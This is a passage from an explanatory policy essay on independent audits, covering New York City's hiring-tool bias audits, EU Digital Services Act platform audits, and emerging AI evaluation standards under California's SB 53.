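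Missing information can greatly change the result. Suppose the earlier example had another 60 applicants of unknown sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 160, or 25%, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.5. If the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to 1.25. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that applicants with missing information are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

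The auditors showed little sign of converging on a better method. The researchers found new 2024 editions of 13 reports from 2023. Almost all kept the same auditor and type of data, but some used records from the same period as before while others added newer ones. New York's experience is only weak evidence against Hadfield and Clark's plan, in which the government would judge the results, because one year is a short time and the law gave auditors no reward for improving their methods. But it shows that having many auditors is not enough to produce better methods.

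The city's officials did not make up for the auditors' failings. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. DLA Piper reports that the department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The city's hotline misdirected 75% of test calls about hiring tools, so complaints might never have reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

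The department's record shows that public accountability cannot replace expertise or effort, although it was another public body that discovered the failure. The department was only checking audits, so its record does not show how well officials would test the tools themselves.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Large firms such as KPMG, EY and Deloitte carry them out, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025). Unlike New York City's law, the act requires the auditor to reach a verdict, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" (text reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). Any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable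 for achieving compliance.

The verdicts are hard to compare because the criteria are loose. For example, a platform must explain its recommendations in "plain and intelligible language", but that phrase has no set definition. Auditors need a "reasonable level of assurance" when they assess a platform's controls, and their evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but the rules do not specify how much is enough.

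In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) studied the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. They looked at the rules on recommendations, advertising to children and the use of sensitive personal data in advertising. The auditors' methods differed considerably, and many checks lacked technical depth.

This is partly because the firms used methods from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure. These work reasonably well for a payment control that will probably operate tomorrow as it did today. But a recommendation system responds to each user, so a small change in account settings or session length can change the result.

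The system under audit also supplies some of the evidence. Earlier research found that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok gave an explanation could have passed the platform. Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors create simulated users and observe what the platform shows them. To check compliance with the rules on advertising to children, auditors could compare the advertisements shown to children's and adults' accounts.

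An audit's findings also depend on which posts are sampled. Sekwenz and colleagues point out that a sample taken before moderation contains what people tried to publish, while one taken afterwards contains what other users will see. An auditor with only the later sample could not tell how often the platform had wrongly deleted lawful posts. The EU's rules require auditors to justify their sampling method but do not prescribe one.

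These were the first audits under a new law, and the methods may improve. Solarova and colleagues did not measure how often the verdicts were wrong, and they warn that very rigid standards could prevent auditors from adapting to different platforms. But experienced private firms initially applied the methods they already knew to a new kind of problem. A regulator of frontier AI should expect the same if it demands a verdict without specifying the evidence it requires.

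### Standards in progress

AI evaluators still have no uniform rules to follow, as NPR reported in September 2026. California's new verification law does not supply them, and state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, has called on countries and leading AI companies to set up standards committees. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement favouring independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Their support shows political demand, but an auditor cannot use it to decide whether a model passes.

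*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, describes an "evidence dilemma" in regulating before good standards exist (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). A government that acts too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, responds by letting frontier developers design their own safety practices while requiring them to disclose the supporting evidence, which public bodies can then use to verify the companies' claims.

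This approach lets an assessor immediately use the developer's own promises as a criterion. Its usefulness depends on how detailed the promises are, and the Carnegie report identifies that level of detail as one of the main choices for California. If a developer promises only to "consider biological risks before release", almost any meeting on the subject would satisfy an auditor. An auditor could properly check a promise to run three named tests on the final version and delay the release if the model exceeds a stated score on any of them. But the developer who made that more careful promise would be easier to catch breaking it, so the state would need to set a minimum level of detail to avoid rewarding vagueness.

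Singer and colleagues say California will also have to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some contributors have an interest in the outcome. One works for Transluce, which evaluates OpenAI's models, and others have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

They also want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Over time, this information could give AI assessors something like the injury and recall records that device reviewers use. To calculate failure rates from it, however, the state would need to know how much people used each model, and developers would have to count incidents in the same way.
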